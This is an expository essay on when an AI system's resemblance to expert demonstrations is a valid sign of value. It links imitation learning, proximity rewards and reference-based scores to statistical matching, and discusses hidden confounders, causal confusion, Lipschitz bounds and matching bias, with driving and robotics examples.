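# When resemblance to exemplary behaviour is a valid sign of value

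## Scoring behaviour by its resemblance to demonstrations

Developers of AI systems often judge a system's behaviour by how closely it resembles an example of what they want. The example, or *demonstration*, might be a recording of an expert driver, a skilled operator's run with a robot arm, or a person's written answer to a question. The closer the *evaluated behaviour* is to the demonstration, the higher it scores. Closeness is a stand-in for *value*, the outcome to expect from the behaviour on the measure that matters, such as whether the car arrives without hitting anything. Statisticians have long used the same kind of inference, called matching, to estimate what would have happened to one person from what happened to similar people. Much of what they have learned about when matching fails also applies to AI.

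Self-driving software supplies a simple case. Bench2Drive, a test that runs in a driving simulator, yields two very different scores for the same system. For the cheap one, the software looks at scenes from an expert's recorded drives and plans a path for each, and the score is the average distance between the planned path and the expert's over the next two seconds. For the expensive one, the software has to drive. *iPad* (2025), a paper on one of the competing systems, puts the course at 220 routes of roughly 150 metres, each with a dangerous situation along the way. (The "expert" is Think2Drive, a program that learned to drive in the same simulator.)

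*Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how far a range of driving systems planned from the expert's path on average, and what share of routes each completed without a violation. UniAD planned closest to the expert, 0.73 metres off, but completed 9.5% of the routes. The paper's own system, also called Hydra-NeXt, was 0.92 metres off and completed 48.2%. Choosing between the two by distance would therefore favour the system that completed far fewer routes.

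In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took seven systems from the same set of results and compared their ranking by distance from the expert with their ranking by driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the closer planner always drives better, and 0 would mean that distance is no guide. They report −0.36, with a p-value of 0.43, but the seven rows they print give about −0.14. Both values have the sign a developer would hope for, but the correlation is weak and seven systems are too few to settle much. The system that planned furthest from the expert, at 1.70 metres, did drive worst. Among the other six, whose distances were all within 28 centimetres of each other, the closer planners drove slightly worse, if anything.

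A driving system can plan paths close to an expert's and still drive badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that measuring a plan's distance from the expert's path tests the software only in situations the expert got into, whereas a car that drives itself has to deal with the situations its own errors create. The survey adds that this measure often penalises a good alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

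The problem with situations also affects newer systems. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several on ordinary turns at junctions. When one system was placed at points along the human driver's route, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. The figure was 12% when the same system continued from wherever its own driving had taken it.

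### Reward, evaluation and filter

The main uses of these scores are to train a system, grade a finished system, and choose training data.

To describe the training use, we need some terms from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better conduct, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. These terms fit a language model well enough if we treat the model as the policy, the prompt plus the words so far as the state, and the finished answer as the trajectory.

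Somebody has to supply the reward, and for many tasks nobody can write down a good one. Hence the *proximity reward*, which rises as behaviour gets closer to a demonstration. Dong, Omori and Ross, in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, study about the simplest version there is. For each state *s* that the learner reaches, they find the nearest state *s*ᵉ anywhere in the expert's trajectory and pay out the distance with a minus sign:

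reward(*s*) = − min distance(*s*, *s*ᵉ)

When a policy learned from scratch with two demonstrations per task and a reward for being close to any expert state, it failed at all nine simulated robot-arm tasks, which included opening a door and using a stick to push a bottle. The likely reason is that the first states of a demonstration also count as expert states, so an arm can earn a high reward by hovering around its starting position. The same reward did well when the learner used a fixed set of recorded trajectories and did not explore. With one learning algorithm, its scores on six maze datasets totalled 404, against 390 for the true reward. On nine walking and running datasets, they totalled 679, against 709 for the true reward. A proximity reward can evidently carry information about value and still be useless to a learner that has to explore.

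In evaluation, the demonstration is usually a reference answer. The classic score for text is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of an answer's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference answers, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the person chose 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matches people's choices 65.1% of the time, so resemblance to the references is a better guide than length, but only by 9.1 percentage points.

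Word overlap can miss that two sentences mean the same thing when they share hardly any words, so many scores compare *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or an image. Similar contents tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists can serve as a measure of how different the contents are. In robotics, embeddings can be used to compare video frames. One common method pairs the frames of the robot's run with those of the demonstration so that the total distance is as small as possible. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small worked example in which a run that visits the right places in reverse order earns exactly the same reward under this method as the correct run.

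A developer can train a model on an evaluation score, as Chang and colleagues did with BLEU. The more usual way to learn from reference answers is *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model to make each next word of the reference text more probable. In reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that overlap more with the reference. Of the two methods, only reinforcement learning scores behaviour that the model itself produced, so questions about the validity of a resemblance score apply most directly to it.

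Filtering applies the score to data instead of conduct. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer legal questions and has a few hundred good examples and several million unsorted documents. The developer could rank the documents by their resemblance to the examples and train on the top of the list. The ranking is useful if it tracks each document's *relevance*, which is how much training on it improves the model's performance on the target task. A document can resemble the examples without being relevant, since a near-copy of an example may teach the model nothing new. Chang and colleagues selected training prompts for low resemblance instead. Out of 50,000 prompts, they kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers overlapped least with the references, because those prompts were hard and training on such prompts had worked best in preliminary experiments.

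### Matching in statistics

Suppose a 64-year-old smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 160 takes a new drug, and a year later her pressure is 138. To know whether the drug helped, her doctor would need to know what her pressure would have been after a year without it. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010), a review of the field, treats this as a missing-data problem, because each person has one outcome with the treatment and one without it, and nobody can observe both.

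So the doctor looks through the records of patients who did not take the drug for the one most like her. He finds a 63-year-old smoker who started at 158 and was at 154 a year later. He uses 154 in place of the missing number and estimates the drug's effect as 138 minus 154, a drop of 16 points. One patient is weak evidence, so he might use the three most similar patients instead. If they ended the year at 154, 149 and 156, the average is 153 and the estimated drop is 15.

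This is *nearest-neighbour matching*, which estimates an unknown outcome from the outcomes of the *k* closest observed cases. Here *k* was first one and then three. The properties on which the doctor compares people (age, smoking, starting blood pressure) are the *features*. The *distance* is the rule that turns differences in features into one number. Somebody has to choose this rule, because the records alone do not show whether a patient who is five years older is a better match than one whose blood pressure is five points higher. A good match on these three features also does not help much if the two patients differ in a fourth that affects blood pressure and that nobody recorded.

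Exact matches are hard to find. Stuart cites a 1947 study of 671 treated and 523 untreated people in which only 23 pairs agreed on all six characteristics. One way round this is to match people on the *propensity score*, which is the probability, given a person's features, that the person belongs to the treated group. The doctor looks for someone who was about equally likely to get the drug, rather than someone of the same age, habits and blood pressure. Such a pair may differ in age or habits, but over many pairs those differences tend to even out between the groups.

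Researchers were matching cases in the first half of the twentieth century, but the theory of matching began with papers Donald Rubin published in 1973, one of them with William Cochran. Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983.

### From patients to behaviours

The demonstrations correspond to the untreated patients in the file, whose outcomes are known. The evaluated behaviour corresponds to the patient whose outcome is missing, and its value is that missing outcome. Instead of age and blood pressure, the features are the positions of a car over two seconds, the words in an answer, or an embedding. The propensity score, which for the doctor was the probability of belonging to the treated group, is now the probability that a behaviour with given features came from the system under test. One minus that score is the probability that it came from the demonstrations,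 which is more convenient for judging behaviour. The developer wants only the missing outcome, so they skip the subtraction the doctor uses to get the drug's effect.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that follows this pattern closely. The self-driving company Waymo built it because distance to a single recorded path was misleading in rare and dangerous situations, where several responses may be reasonable. For each situation, people marked three possible paths from 0 to 10, chosen to include poor ones. A new plan that stays near a marked path gets that path's mark. At normal speeds and three seconds ahead, "near" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. Beyond that margin, the mark shrinks tenfold with every further margin's width. The plan gets the best result from the three paths, and never less than 4. This is nearest-neighbour matching against examples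 with good and bad outcomes, although the outcomes here are opinions about paths that no car drove. Across 19 systems, the new score agreed only roughly with plain distance to the recorded path, and one of the best systems by distance scored well below most of the others.

Most resemblance scores are computed without any record of bad outcomes, and the analogy with statistical matching is loose on this point. Statisticians deliberately keep outcomes out of the matching. Stuart advises against using them even when they are available, since a researcher could then pick the matches that give the answer they want. Developers, however, select demonstrations because they turned out well. In their experiments with recorded trajectories, Dong and colleagues used the trajectory with the highest total reward in each dataset as the demonstration, then deleted the rewards from all the data.

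If every untreated patient in the doctor's file had recovered, averaging the outcomes of the nearest three would predict recovery for anybody, however ill, because there would be no bad outcomes to compare against. Resemblance scores avoid this problem by using distance in place of the outcome. For the doctor, a large distance to the nearest match is a reason to distrust the estimate. In a proximity reward, the distance is itself the estimate, so behaviour far from the demonstrations counts as bad. The demonstrations contain no evidence that distant behaviour is worse. That is often a sensible guess about the task, since most ways of turning a steering wheel are worse than an expert's, but the matching has not established it.

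Often there is no recorded outcome even for the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this in its definition of imitation learning, in which the learner watches an expert and never sees the reward. We must then also assume that the demonstrations are good, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that they may contain errors and mix the styles of different operators. A demonstration that was good in its original setting can also fail in another. Gao and colleagues replayed recorded human drives in HUGSIM, a simulator that adds vehicles to real scenes. The replayed drives could not brake for the added vehicles, and 12% of the turns failed, all through collisions.

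Patients also do not try to resemble their matches, whereas a policy is trained to resemble the demonstrations for as long as the reward keeps rising. It will end up with whichever part of the resemblance is easiest to achieve. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learning from recordings of experts, describes a task with a pen and a box in which the agent could get reward by moving to the box, as the expert had, but without the pen.

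## What must hold for resemblance to indicate value

Let *x* be the features of a behaviour and V(*x*) the average value of behaviour with those features. We take an average because two drives with the same features can end differently, for example if a pedestrian steps out in front of one of the cars.

A developer who scores behaviour by resemblance may be relying on either of two claims about V: that a behaviour is worth about as much as its nearest demonstration, or that, of any two behaviours, the one closer to the demonstrations is better. The doctor needed only the first claim to fill in a patient's missing blood pressure. A proximity reward depends on the second, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores higher. A developer who picks the driving system with the smallest average distance from the expert also relies on the second claim.

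Ranking behaviours by their resemblance to a demonstration requires more than nearby behaviours having similar value. Suppose a demonstration is worth 10, and so is every behaviour within a distance of 1, as might be true of a car that keeps slightly to the left or right of the expert's path in an empty lane. Ranking these behaviours by distance is pointless because they are all worth the same. Now suppose the expert brakes a little late, so that value rises from 10 to 11 as the car brakes earlier. The behaviours are still worth about as much as the demonstration, but the closest one is the worst. For closer to mean better, value must fall steadily with distance, and equally fast in every direction. Otherwise a behaviour that is a little off in a dangerous direction will outrank one that is further off in a harmless direction.

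A score can be highest for the best behaviour and still rank other behaviour badly. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that in some tasks a reward can be highest for the expert's policy yet equal for two other policies, one far worse than the other. A proximity reward is always highest at the demonstrations, so being highest there is no evidence that it ranks other behaviour correctly.

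### Conditions for similar value

We can infer that a behaviour is good from its closeness to a demonstration only if four conditions hold. The demonstrations must be good, they must not differ from the evaluated behaviour in any unmeasured factor, they must cover that behaviour, and value must change slowly with distance.

Using several demonstrations can average out random errors, but not an error that the demonstrations share. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned a picking task by copying demonstrations that contained artificial errors. The arm succeeded in 44% of attempts when the errors were scattered evenly around zero, but in only 9% when they were all in the same direction. Repairing the demonstrations first raised these figures to 91% and 76%. Shared errors also occur in written answers if people chose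 the examples by rating them. Cho, in the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), points out that raters often prefer a longer answer because they assume a better answerer would write more.

An *unmeasured factor* is something that affects value and differs between the demonstrations and the evaluated behaviour but is not among the features. If there is one, the expert's behaviour and the system's can have the same features but different expected outcomes, so no single V(*x*) applies to both.

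Coverage, which statisticians call *overlap*, means that demonstrations occur wherever the evaluated behaviour occurs. Without it, even the closest demonstration may be very different from the behaviour being evaluated.

How much a long way matters depends on how fast value changes, and here we can be exact. Let *d* be a demonstration, and let L be the most that value can change per unit of distance. Then

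|V(*x*) − V(*d*)| ≤ L × distance(*x*, *d*)

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit *Lipschitz*. Take a demonstration worth 10 and let L be 4. The value of a behaviour at distance 0.5 can differ from the demonstration's by at most 2, so it lies between 8 and 12. At distance 3, the difference can be as large as 12, so the value could be anywhere from −2 to 22, a range too wide to be much use.

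More demonstrations can narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this bound to estimate how well a new decision rule would do in cases that past records do not cover. They prove that the best limits come from checking every recorded case and keeping the tightest. Suppose the behaviour at distance 0.5 from our demonstration is also at distance 1 from another demonstration, worth 14. The behaviour's value must then also lie between 10 and 18, which narrows its range to between 10 and 12. The lower limit now comes from the more distant demonstration, which matching to the nearest neighbour would have ignored.

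Somebody has to choose L, and the choice only makes sense for a particular set of features and a particular distance. If L is too small, the ranges may exclude the true expected outcomes. Increasing L makes this less likely but widens the ranges, perhaps until they are useless. Khan and colleagues tried several values on a dataset with eight features between 0 and 1 and outcomes of 0 or 1. They could rule out L = 1, because the fitted outcomes changed faster than that in nearly every sample of 2,000 cases. No sample contradicted L = 5. But with L = 5, two cases that agree on seven features and differ by 0.2 on the eighth can have expected outcomes of 0 and 1, so the expected outcome of one puts no limit on that of the other.

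Their check needs recorded outcomes that vary, so a developer who has only successful demonstrations cannot run it and has to argue for L from knowledge of the task. For some features, no such argument will work. If the distance between two written answers depends on how many words they share, then "do take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol" are very close, even though they give opposite advice.

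A small L is also hard to defend in tasks with many steps, because small differences can grow. Maran, Metelli and Restelli, in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022), prove a version of the bound for a whole policy. It limits how much total reward an imitator can lose, compared with the expert, to

L / (1 − γ) × the average distance between their actions

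The average is over the states that the expert visits, and L is the most that expected total reward can change per unit of difference in state or action. The *discount factor* γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

Maran and colleagues then show that there may be no finite L. In their example, an object has a position between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the position by 1.15, up to those limits, and the reward at each step equals the position. With γ = 0.75, L is about 7.3. With γ = 0.9, no finite L exists. An object that starts just to the right of zero ends up at 1, one that starts just to the left ends up at −1, and the discount no longer shrinks the later rewards fast enough to offset the growing gap between them. The general guarantee of a finite L requires differences to grow more slowly than the discount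 shrinks them, a condition Maran and colleagues call "very demanding and often unrealistic".

They prove a weaker bound for such tasks, in which the distance is raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½ and L = 4, a behaviour at distance 0.01 can differ in value from the demonstration by 0.4, whereas the ordinary bound would allow 0.04. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if the system it controls looks harmless. When a policy chooses from a finite list, as a language model does with words, the growth is at most polynomial. Pure copying also avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

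### With only good examples

Suppose "good" means worth at least 8. With L = 4 and a demonstration worth 10, every behaviour within a distance of 0.5 is good. To show that a behaviour is bad, we would need the upper end of its range to be below 8, but the upper end is 10 + 4 × distance, which is never less than 10. If 10 is the highest possible value, the upper end is always exactly 10. So no good demonstration can show that a behaviour is bad, however far away the behaviour is.

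A bad example can set an upper limit on a behaviour's value. If the example is worth 2 and the behaviour is at a distance of 0.5 from it, the behaviour is worth at most 4. Waymo's raters scored poor paths as well as good ones, so their scores can be evidence against a plan, which distance from an expert's path cannot be.

There may be good ways to act that don't resemble the expert's. On the Atari game BeamRider, the expert in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) scored about 1,900 points on average, while an agent that learned from the expert's demonstrations and also explored scored about 11,500. The agent must have played differently from the expert, and a measure of value that fell with distance from the expert's behaviour would have penalized it for that difference.

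Treating distance from exemplary behaviour as evidence of bad behaviour requires assuming that departures do harm. Brown and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. Their method trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then mixes in more and more random actions, assuming that each increase makes the result worse. It then learns a reward from the resulting ranking and trains a new policy on that reward. The assumption is sensible for random departures. The final policies also departed from the demonstrations, but not at random, and they often did much better than the demonstrator.

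There is some evidence that the assumption often holds in robotics. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot's run looks unusual. It detected failures effectively without any examples of failure to learn from. A threshold based on successful runs can keep false alarms rare, but how many failures it catches depends on the task. If there are few ways to pick up a mug and many ways to drop it, most unusual runs are probably failures.

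The harm an error does also depends on the use. When a monitor raises a false alarm, someone has to check the robot, but a proximity reward with the same error will train the policy to stop using a better method.

### Information that the features omit

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film cars on a highway. The films record the speed and position of a car and the one ahead of it, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver behind is watching.

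To show how much this can matter, they reduce the situation to variables with two possible values. The traffic and the tail light are each 0 or 1, set by separate tosses of a fair coin. The driver should accelerate if the two values match and should not if they differ. The driver sees both values, always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1 every time.

If the data leave out the tail light, the driver seems to accelerate at random half the time, whatever the state of the traffic. A policy that copies this pattern perfectly also chooses at random, so it is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Its behaviour is identical to the driver's on the recorded features, so the distance is zero and the bound gives it a value of exactly 1 for any L, which is 0.5 too high. More recordings would not help, since they would all lack the tail light.

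Imitation can succeed even when some information is hidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy can match the expert if it sees everything the expert acted on and nothing hidden influences both action and outcome. They also give a criterion for the harder case, in which the policy and the expert see different things and we know only which factors influence which. Imitation is then sure to succeed if and only if some set of recorded features accounts for every connection between action and outcome except the effect of the action itself. The tail light example fails this test because the light influences both what the driver does and whether that action is right. If the light influenced the driver but did not otherwise affect the outcome, copying the driver's average behaviour would work as well as driving with the light in view.

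Sound is easily lost in the same way. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of car horns, which a driver hears and a purely visual dataset omits. The expert's identity can also be lost. If several people supplied the demonstrations and nobody recorded who did what, then, as Cho explains, the unknown person influences both the car's situation and the next action. For example, a cautious driver leaves a long gap and also brakes gently. A policy trained on everyone's data together may learn to brake gently whenever the gap is long, which reflects how cautious drivers behave but may not be a good rule. Some factors are hidden even from the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately, as noise that disturbs both the state and the action.

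The problem is common where one program teaches another. Developers often train the teacher with information that the student will not have, because the teacher then learns faster and performs better. *RAIL* (2026) states that the student can match the teacher if adding the teacher's observations to the student's would not help us predict the teacher's action. When two situations look alike to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student cannot match the teacher in both.

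The missing information may even be present in the input. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the student is a model that answers questions about images, and its teacher is a copy of the same model that is given an enlarged crop of the relevant part. The crop contains no pixels that the student lacks, but the student's internal representation of the whole image does not resolve the detail, and fitting the teacher's answers more closely cannot recover it. The same should apply to a resemblance score based on embeddings, since an embedding may lose a detail that the camera recorded, such as the tail light.

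One remedy is to record the information the expert used, and another is to withhold it from the expert. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method that automatically hides the teacher's private information, such as the location of a goal, while the teacher is still learning, so that the teacher has to learn to act in a way the student can copy. This is possible when the teacher is a program, but nobody can make a human driver ignore the tail light.

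### Copying a symptom

An imitator can also fail when the features omit nothing. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), imagine two neural networks that learn to drive by *behavioural cloning*, that is, by learning to predict the expert's action from the recorded scene. One network gets the view through the windshield. The other also gets the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because there is a pedestrian in front of the car, and the light comes on as a result. But the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings, so the network with the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

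De Haan and colleagues produced this *causal confusion* in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy observed. Policies given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra information was better at predicting expert actions it had not trained on but scored fewer points.

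They also reprint results from an earlier experiment with driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Agreement with the expert on recorded scenes is a measure of resemblance, and here the policy that scored higher on it drove worse.

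Their solution starts by training one network to act on any subset of the features. The right subset would contain the causes of the expert's actions and leave out the symptoms, but it can't be identified from the recordings alone. It can be found either by running the network with different subsets and comparing the total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On two of the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert answers did not. De Haan and colleagues think this is probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. The method also needs features that each describe one thing. When they scrambled the features of one task so that each mixed several things together, performance dropped.

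Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), accept that these failures happen but dispute the explanation. The previous action is recorded in the data, so it is not a hidden factor. Behavioural cloning would learn the right rule given a flexible enough policy and unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation. In their account, the policy fails because its own mistakes lead it into situations that the expert rarely met. A car that brakes by mistake now has "braking" as its previous action, so it keeps braking.

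Spencer and colleagues cite a known worst-case result in which a policy errs in a fraction ε of its decisions over T steps and its loss can grow as T²ε. An imitator that could keep asking the expert would lose only about Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, these losses are 100 and 1, and a loss of 100 is as bad as being wrong at every step. They concede that a truly hidden factor would ruin imitation even with unlimited data.

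The dispute matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. With the brake light, it should help to collect demonstrations in which the light does not predict the right action, such as a driver releasing the brake while the light is still on. With the tail light that the drone missed, more demonstrations won't solve the problem unless they include the tail light.

Seven years of further work have produced many fixes, but according to Guo, Dong and colleagues in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each new case has needed its own, and nobody has shown that any of them carries over to another case. The only general remedy is to have an expert label the situations that the policy gets itself into, which is expensive. The cases they review include driving policies that saw the car's speed and learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tied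 their actions to the position of the camera and ignored their instructions. *BPP* (2026) reports that most of the best robot policies still act on the current observation alone, and adding a history of observations often makes them worse. Large pretrained robot models are affected too, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes their sensitivity to irrelevant things in view as unresolved.

Guo and colleagues add a case in which more data cannot help even though everything is visible. They keep a large robot model fixed and train a small module to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The module should learn the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If it receives the model's action as an input, however, it can cancel that action and learn the operator's whole action from scratch. They prove that the two learning problems are then the same, so the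 small module is left with a task that the large model had already failed at. They fix this by withholding the model's action from the module. On a real task of inserting a plug into a socket, the corrected system succeeded 53% of the time after two hours of human data, up from 10%.

The score can also suffer from causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a study in which rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of robot runs depended on the wrong features in all three tasks, even after a large number of choices. Recorded failures do not always prevent this confusion. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf with one of two motions, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly occurred with a different background colour, and the robot learned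 to choose the motion by colour. A method that trained classifiers to tell failed runs from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the book on top. Another method traced them to demonstrations that paired a horizontal pull with a white background, and after the data was rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

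## The error from matches that are close but not exact

Even if the features omit nothing and every demonstration has a recorded outcome, matching still produces an error, because the closest match is rarely identical to the case it stands for. The doctor's patient started the year with a blood pressure of 160, while her closest match started at 158. If untreated patients who start 2 points higher also finish 2 points higher on average, the match's final pressure of 154 is 2 points too low as an estimate of what hers would have been without the drug. Correcting for this raises the drug's estimated effect from 16 points to about 18.

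Errors like this can cancel over many patients when some matches start lower than the patient and others start higher. But doctors mostly give such a drug to people with high blood pressure, so the untreated matches will tend to start lower, and most of the errors will go the same way. The *matching bias* is the part of the error that does not cancel.

The same thing happens when a developer estimates the average value of a system's behaviour. For each evaluated behaviour *x*, let *x*′ be the nearest demonstration. The recorded outcome of that demonstration is V(*x*′) plus some random noise. The developer uses this outcome in place of V(*x*), so

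estimated average − true average = average of [V(*x*′) − V(*x*)] + average noise

The first term on the right is the matching bias. If the developer uses *k* neighbours for each behaviour, V(*x*′) becomes the average of V over those *k* demonstrations.

### How fast the bias shrinks

If V is Lipschitz, each difference V(*x*′) − V(*x*) is at most L times the distance between the two behaviours, so this bound on the bias depends on how far away the neighbours are. Let *d* now be the number of features, and suppose that *n* demonstrations are spread fairly evenly over the possible behaviours. The region containing a behaviour's *k* nearest demonstrations then takes up about *k*/*n* of the total volume. A cube of that volume has sides of length (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*), so the neighbours are roughly that far away, and the bias is at most of that order. With 10,000 demonstrations, one neighbour and features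 that run from 0 to 1, this distance is 0.01 for two features and 0.1 for four.

The bias shrinks faster if V is smooth, meaning that it looks like a straight line when we zoom in far enough. Suppose V rises by 4 for each unit we move to the right. A match 0.1 to the right of the behaviour makes the estimate 0.4 too high, and a match 0.1 to the left makes it 0.4 too low. These errors cancel on average if demonstrations are about equally common on both sides. Two smaller errors remain, because V may curve and demonstrations may be a little denser on one side. Both are proportional to the square of the distance to the match, so the bias is of order (*k*/*n*)^(2/*d*).

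This cancelling needs demonstrations on both sides of a behaviour, but a behaviour at the edge of what is possible has them on only one side. For example, a car cannot go slower than a standstill, so every inexact match for a stationary car is a faster one. If the nearest match is typically at a distance *r*, the error fails to cancel only for behaviours within about *r* of the edge. These make up a fraction of order *r* of all behaviours and have errors of order *r*, so they add only about *r*² to the average error, which is no worse than what the curve in V adds.

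Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, worked out when this argument holds. The main condition is that the share of evaluated behaviour within a small distance of the edge must be at most proportional to that distance. A second condition rules out certain sharp spikes, because a behaviour near the tip of a spike has too little space around it in which to find matches. Both conditions hold for any convex region and for any region with a smooth boundary, provided the evaluated behaviour isn't packed too densely anywhere. It takes a rather contrived shape, such as infinitely many thin rings inside one another, to have too much edge. (With a single feature, the rate they prove is (*k*/*n*)^(3/2), slightly slower than the formula would suggest.)

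Earlier proofs of the faster rate assumed that the evaluated cases lie well inside the region that the possible matches cover. That assumption excludes even the simple situation in which both groups are spread evenly over the same region. It also excludes any study that matches treated and untreated patients in both directions, since each group would have to lie strictly inside the other.

### Bias against noise

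For a single behaviour with one match, noise does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate, because the estimate always uses only one outcome. Noise does shrink in the average over many behaviours, because no demonstration is matched very often, so the average draws on many separate outcomes whose noise largely cancels. With *n* demonstrations and *m* evaluated behaviours, the variance is of order 1/*n* + 1/*m*. If both numbers grow at the same rate, the noise is typically of order 1/√*n*, so quadrupling both halves it. This is the usual rate in statistics for a good estimate, and it does not depend on the number of features.

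The number of features affects the bias. With one neighbour, the bias is of order *n*^(−1/*d*) when V is only Lipschitz, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* only with one or two features. When V is smooth and the boundary is well behaved, the bias is of order *n*^(−2/*d*), and Viel and colleagues show that simple matching then reaches the usual 1/√*n* rate with up to four features. With more features, the bias shrinks more slowly than the noise and makes up most of the error as *n* grows.

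*Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2006) had already shown that simple matching does not reach the usual rate in general. Until then, researchers had used it widely without knowing how it behaved in large samples. In the paper's results, only continuous features count towards *d*. A yes-or-no feature such as smoking is excluded because, with enough data, every patient can have a match who agrees on it exactly. Randomising the treatment does not make the bias shrink faster, so it is not enough for the two groups to be alike overall.

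One way to reduce this bias is to have far more possible matches than cases to match. In a draft of the paper, Abadie and Imbens (2004) prove that the bias becomes negligible if the number of untreated patients grows faster than the number of treated patients raised to the power *d*/2, where *d* is the number of features. With four features, that means faster than the square of the number of treated patients. A developer with 100 drives to evaluate would then want well over 10,000 demonstrations. This figure is very rough because the result is about growth rates, not particular sample sizes.

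Estimates that reach the usual rate can still differ in variance, which has a known lower limit. Matching without correction was previously known to attain this limit for treatment effects only with one feature. Viel and colleagues also extended this result to three features, provided that *k* grows slowly with the amount of data. With four features, the bias is as large as the noise, and the result no longer holds.

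### One neighbour or many

Using more neighbours averages out more noise for each behaviour, but the extra neighbours are further away. Many researchers set *k* to 1 because, as Viel (2026) explains in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, the variance of the final average is of order 1/*n* whatever *k* is, while the bias grows with *k*. More neighbours can lower the variance by a constant factor, though not by much. Abadie and Imbens calculate that, with a single feature, the variance is less than 50% above the lower limit with one match and less than 10% above it with five.

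This reasoning applies to an average over many behaviours. The variance of the estimate for a single behaviour is proportional to 1/*k*, so a developer has an extra reason to use more neighbours when scoring each drive separately rather than only estimating a system's average.

*Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2002) shows how much bias a large *k* can add. The paper simulates a job training programme that raised everyone's yearly earnings by exactly $2,000. Each of the 10,000 simulated datasets had 185 trainees and 2,490 people for comparison, with nine features such as age, education and previous earnings. With one match per trainee, the estimated effect was $490 too low on average. With 4, 16 and 64 matches, it was too low by $850, $1,800 and $3,270. The standard deviation of the estimates fell from $720 with one match to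 $580 with four, and barely changed with more.

The bias went in one direction because the comparison group was much better off. Based on their features alone, its members would have earned about $19,000 more than the trainees. A trainee's closest match therefore tended to be slightly better off than the trainee, and each further match was usually even better off.

The error bars barely reflected this error because they measure noise. An interval that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 93% of the time with one match, 72% with four, 7% with 16 and essentially never with 64.

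### When every demonstration is exemplary

Demonstrations are a comparison group that somebody chose for its high value. Suppose a single feature *x* measures how far a car is from the ideal line, and the value of a behaviour is V(*x*) = 10 − *x*². Every demonstration is perfect, so all of them have *x* = 0 and a value of 10. The system under test produces three behaviours, at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Matching assigns each one the value of its nearest demonstration, which is 10. Their true values are 9, 6 and 1, with a mean of 5.33, so the estimated mean is 4.67 too high.

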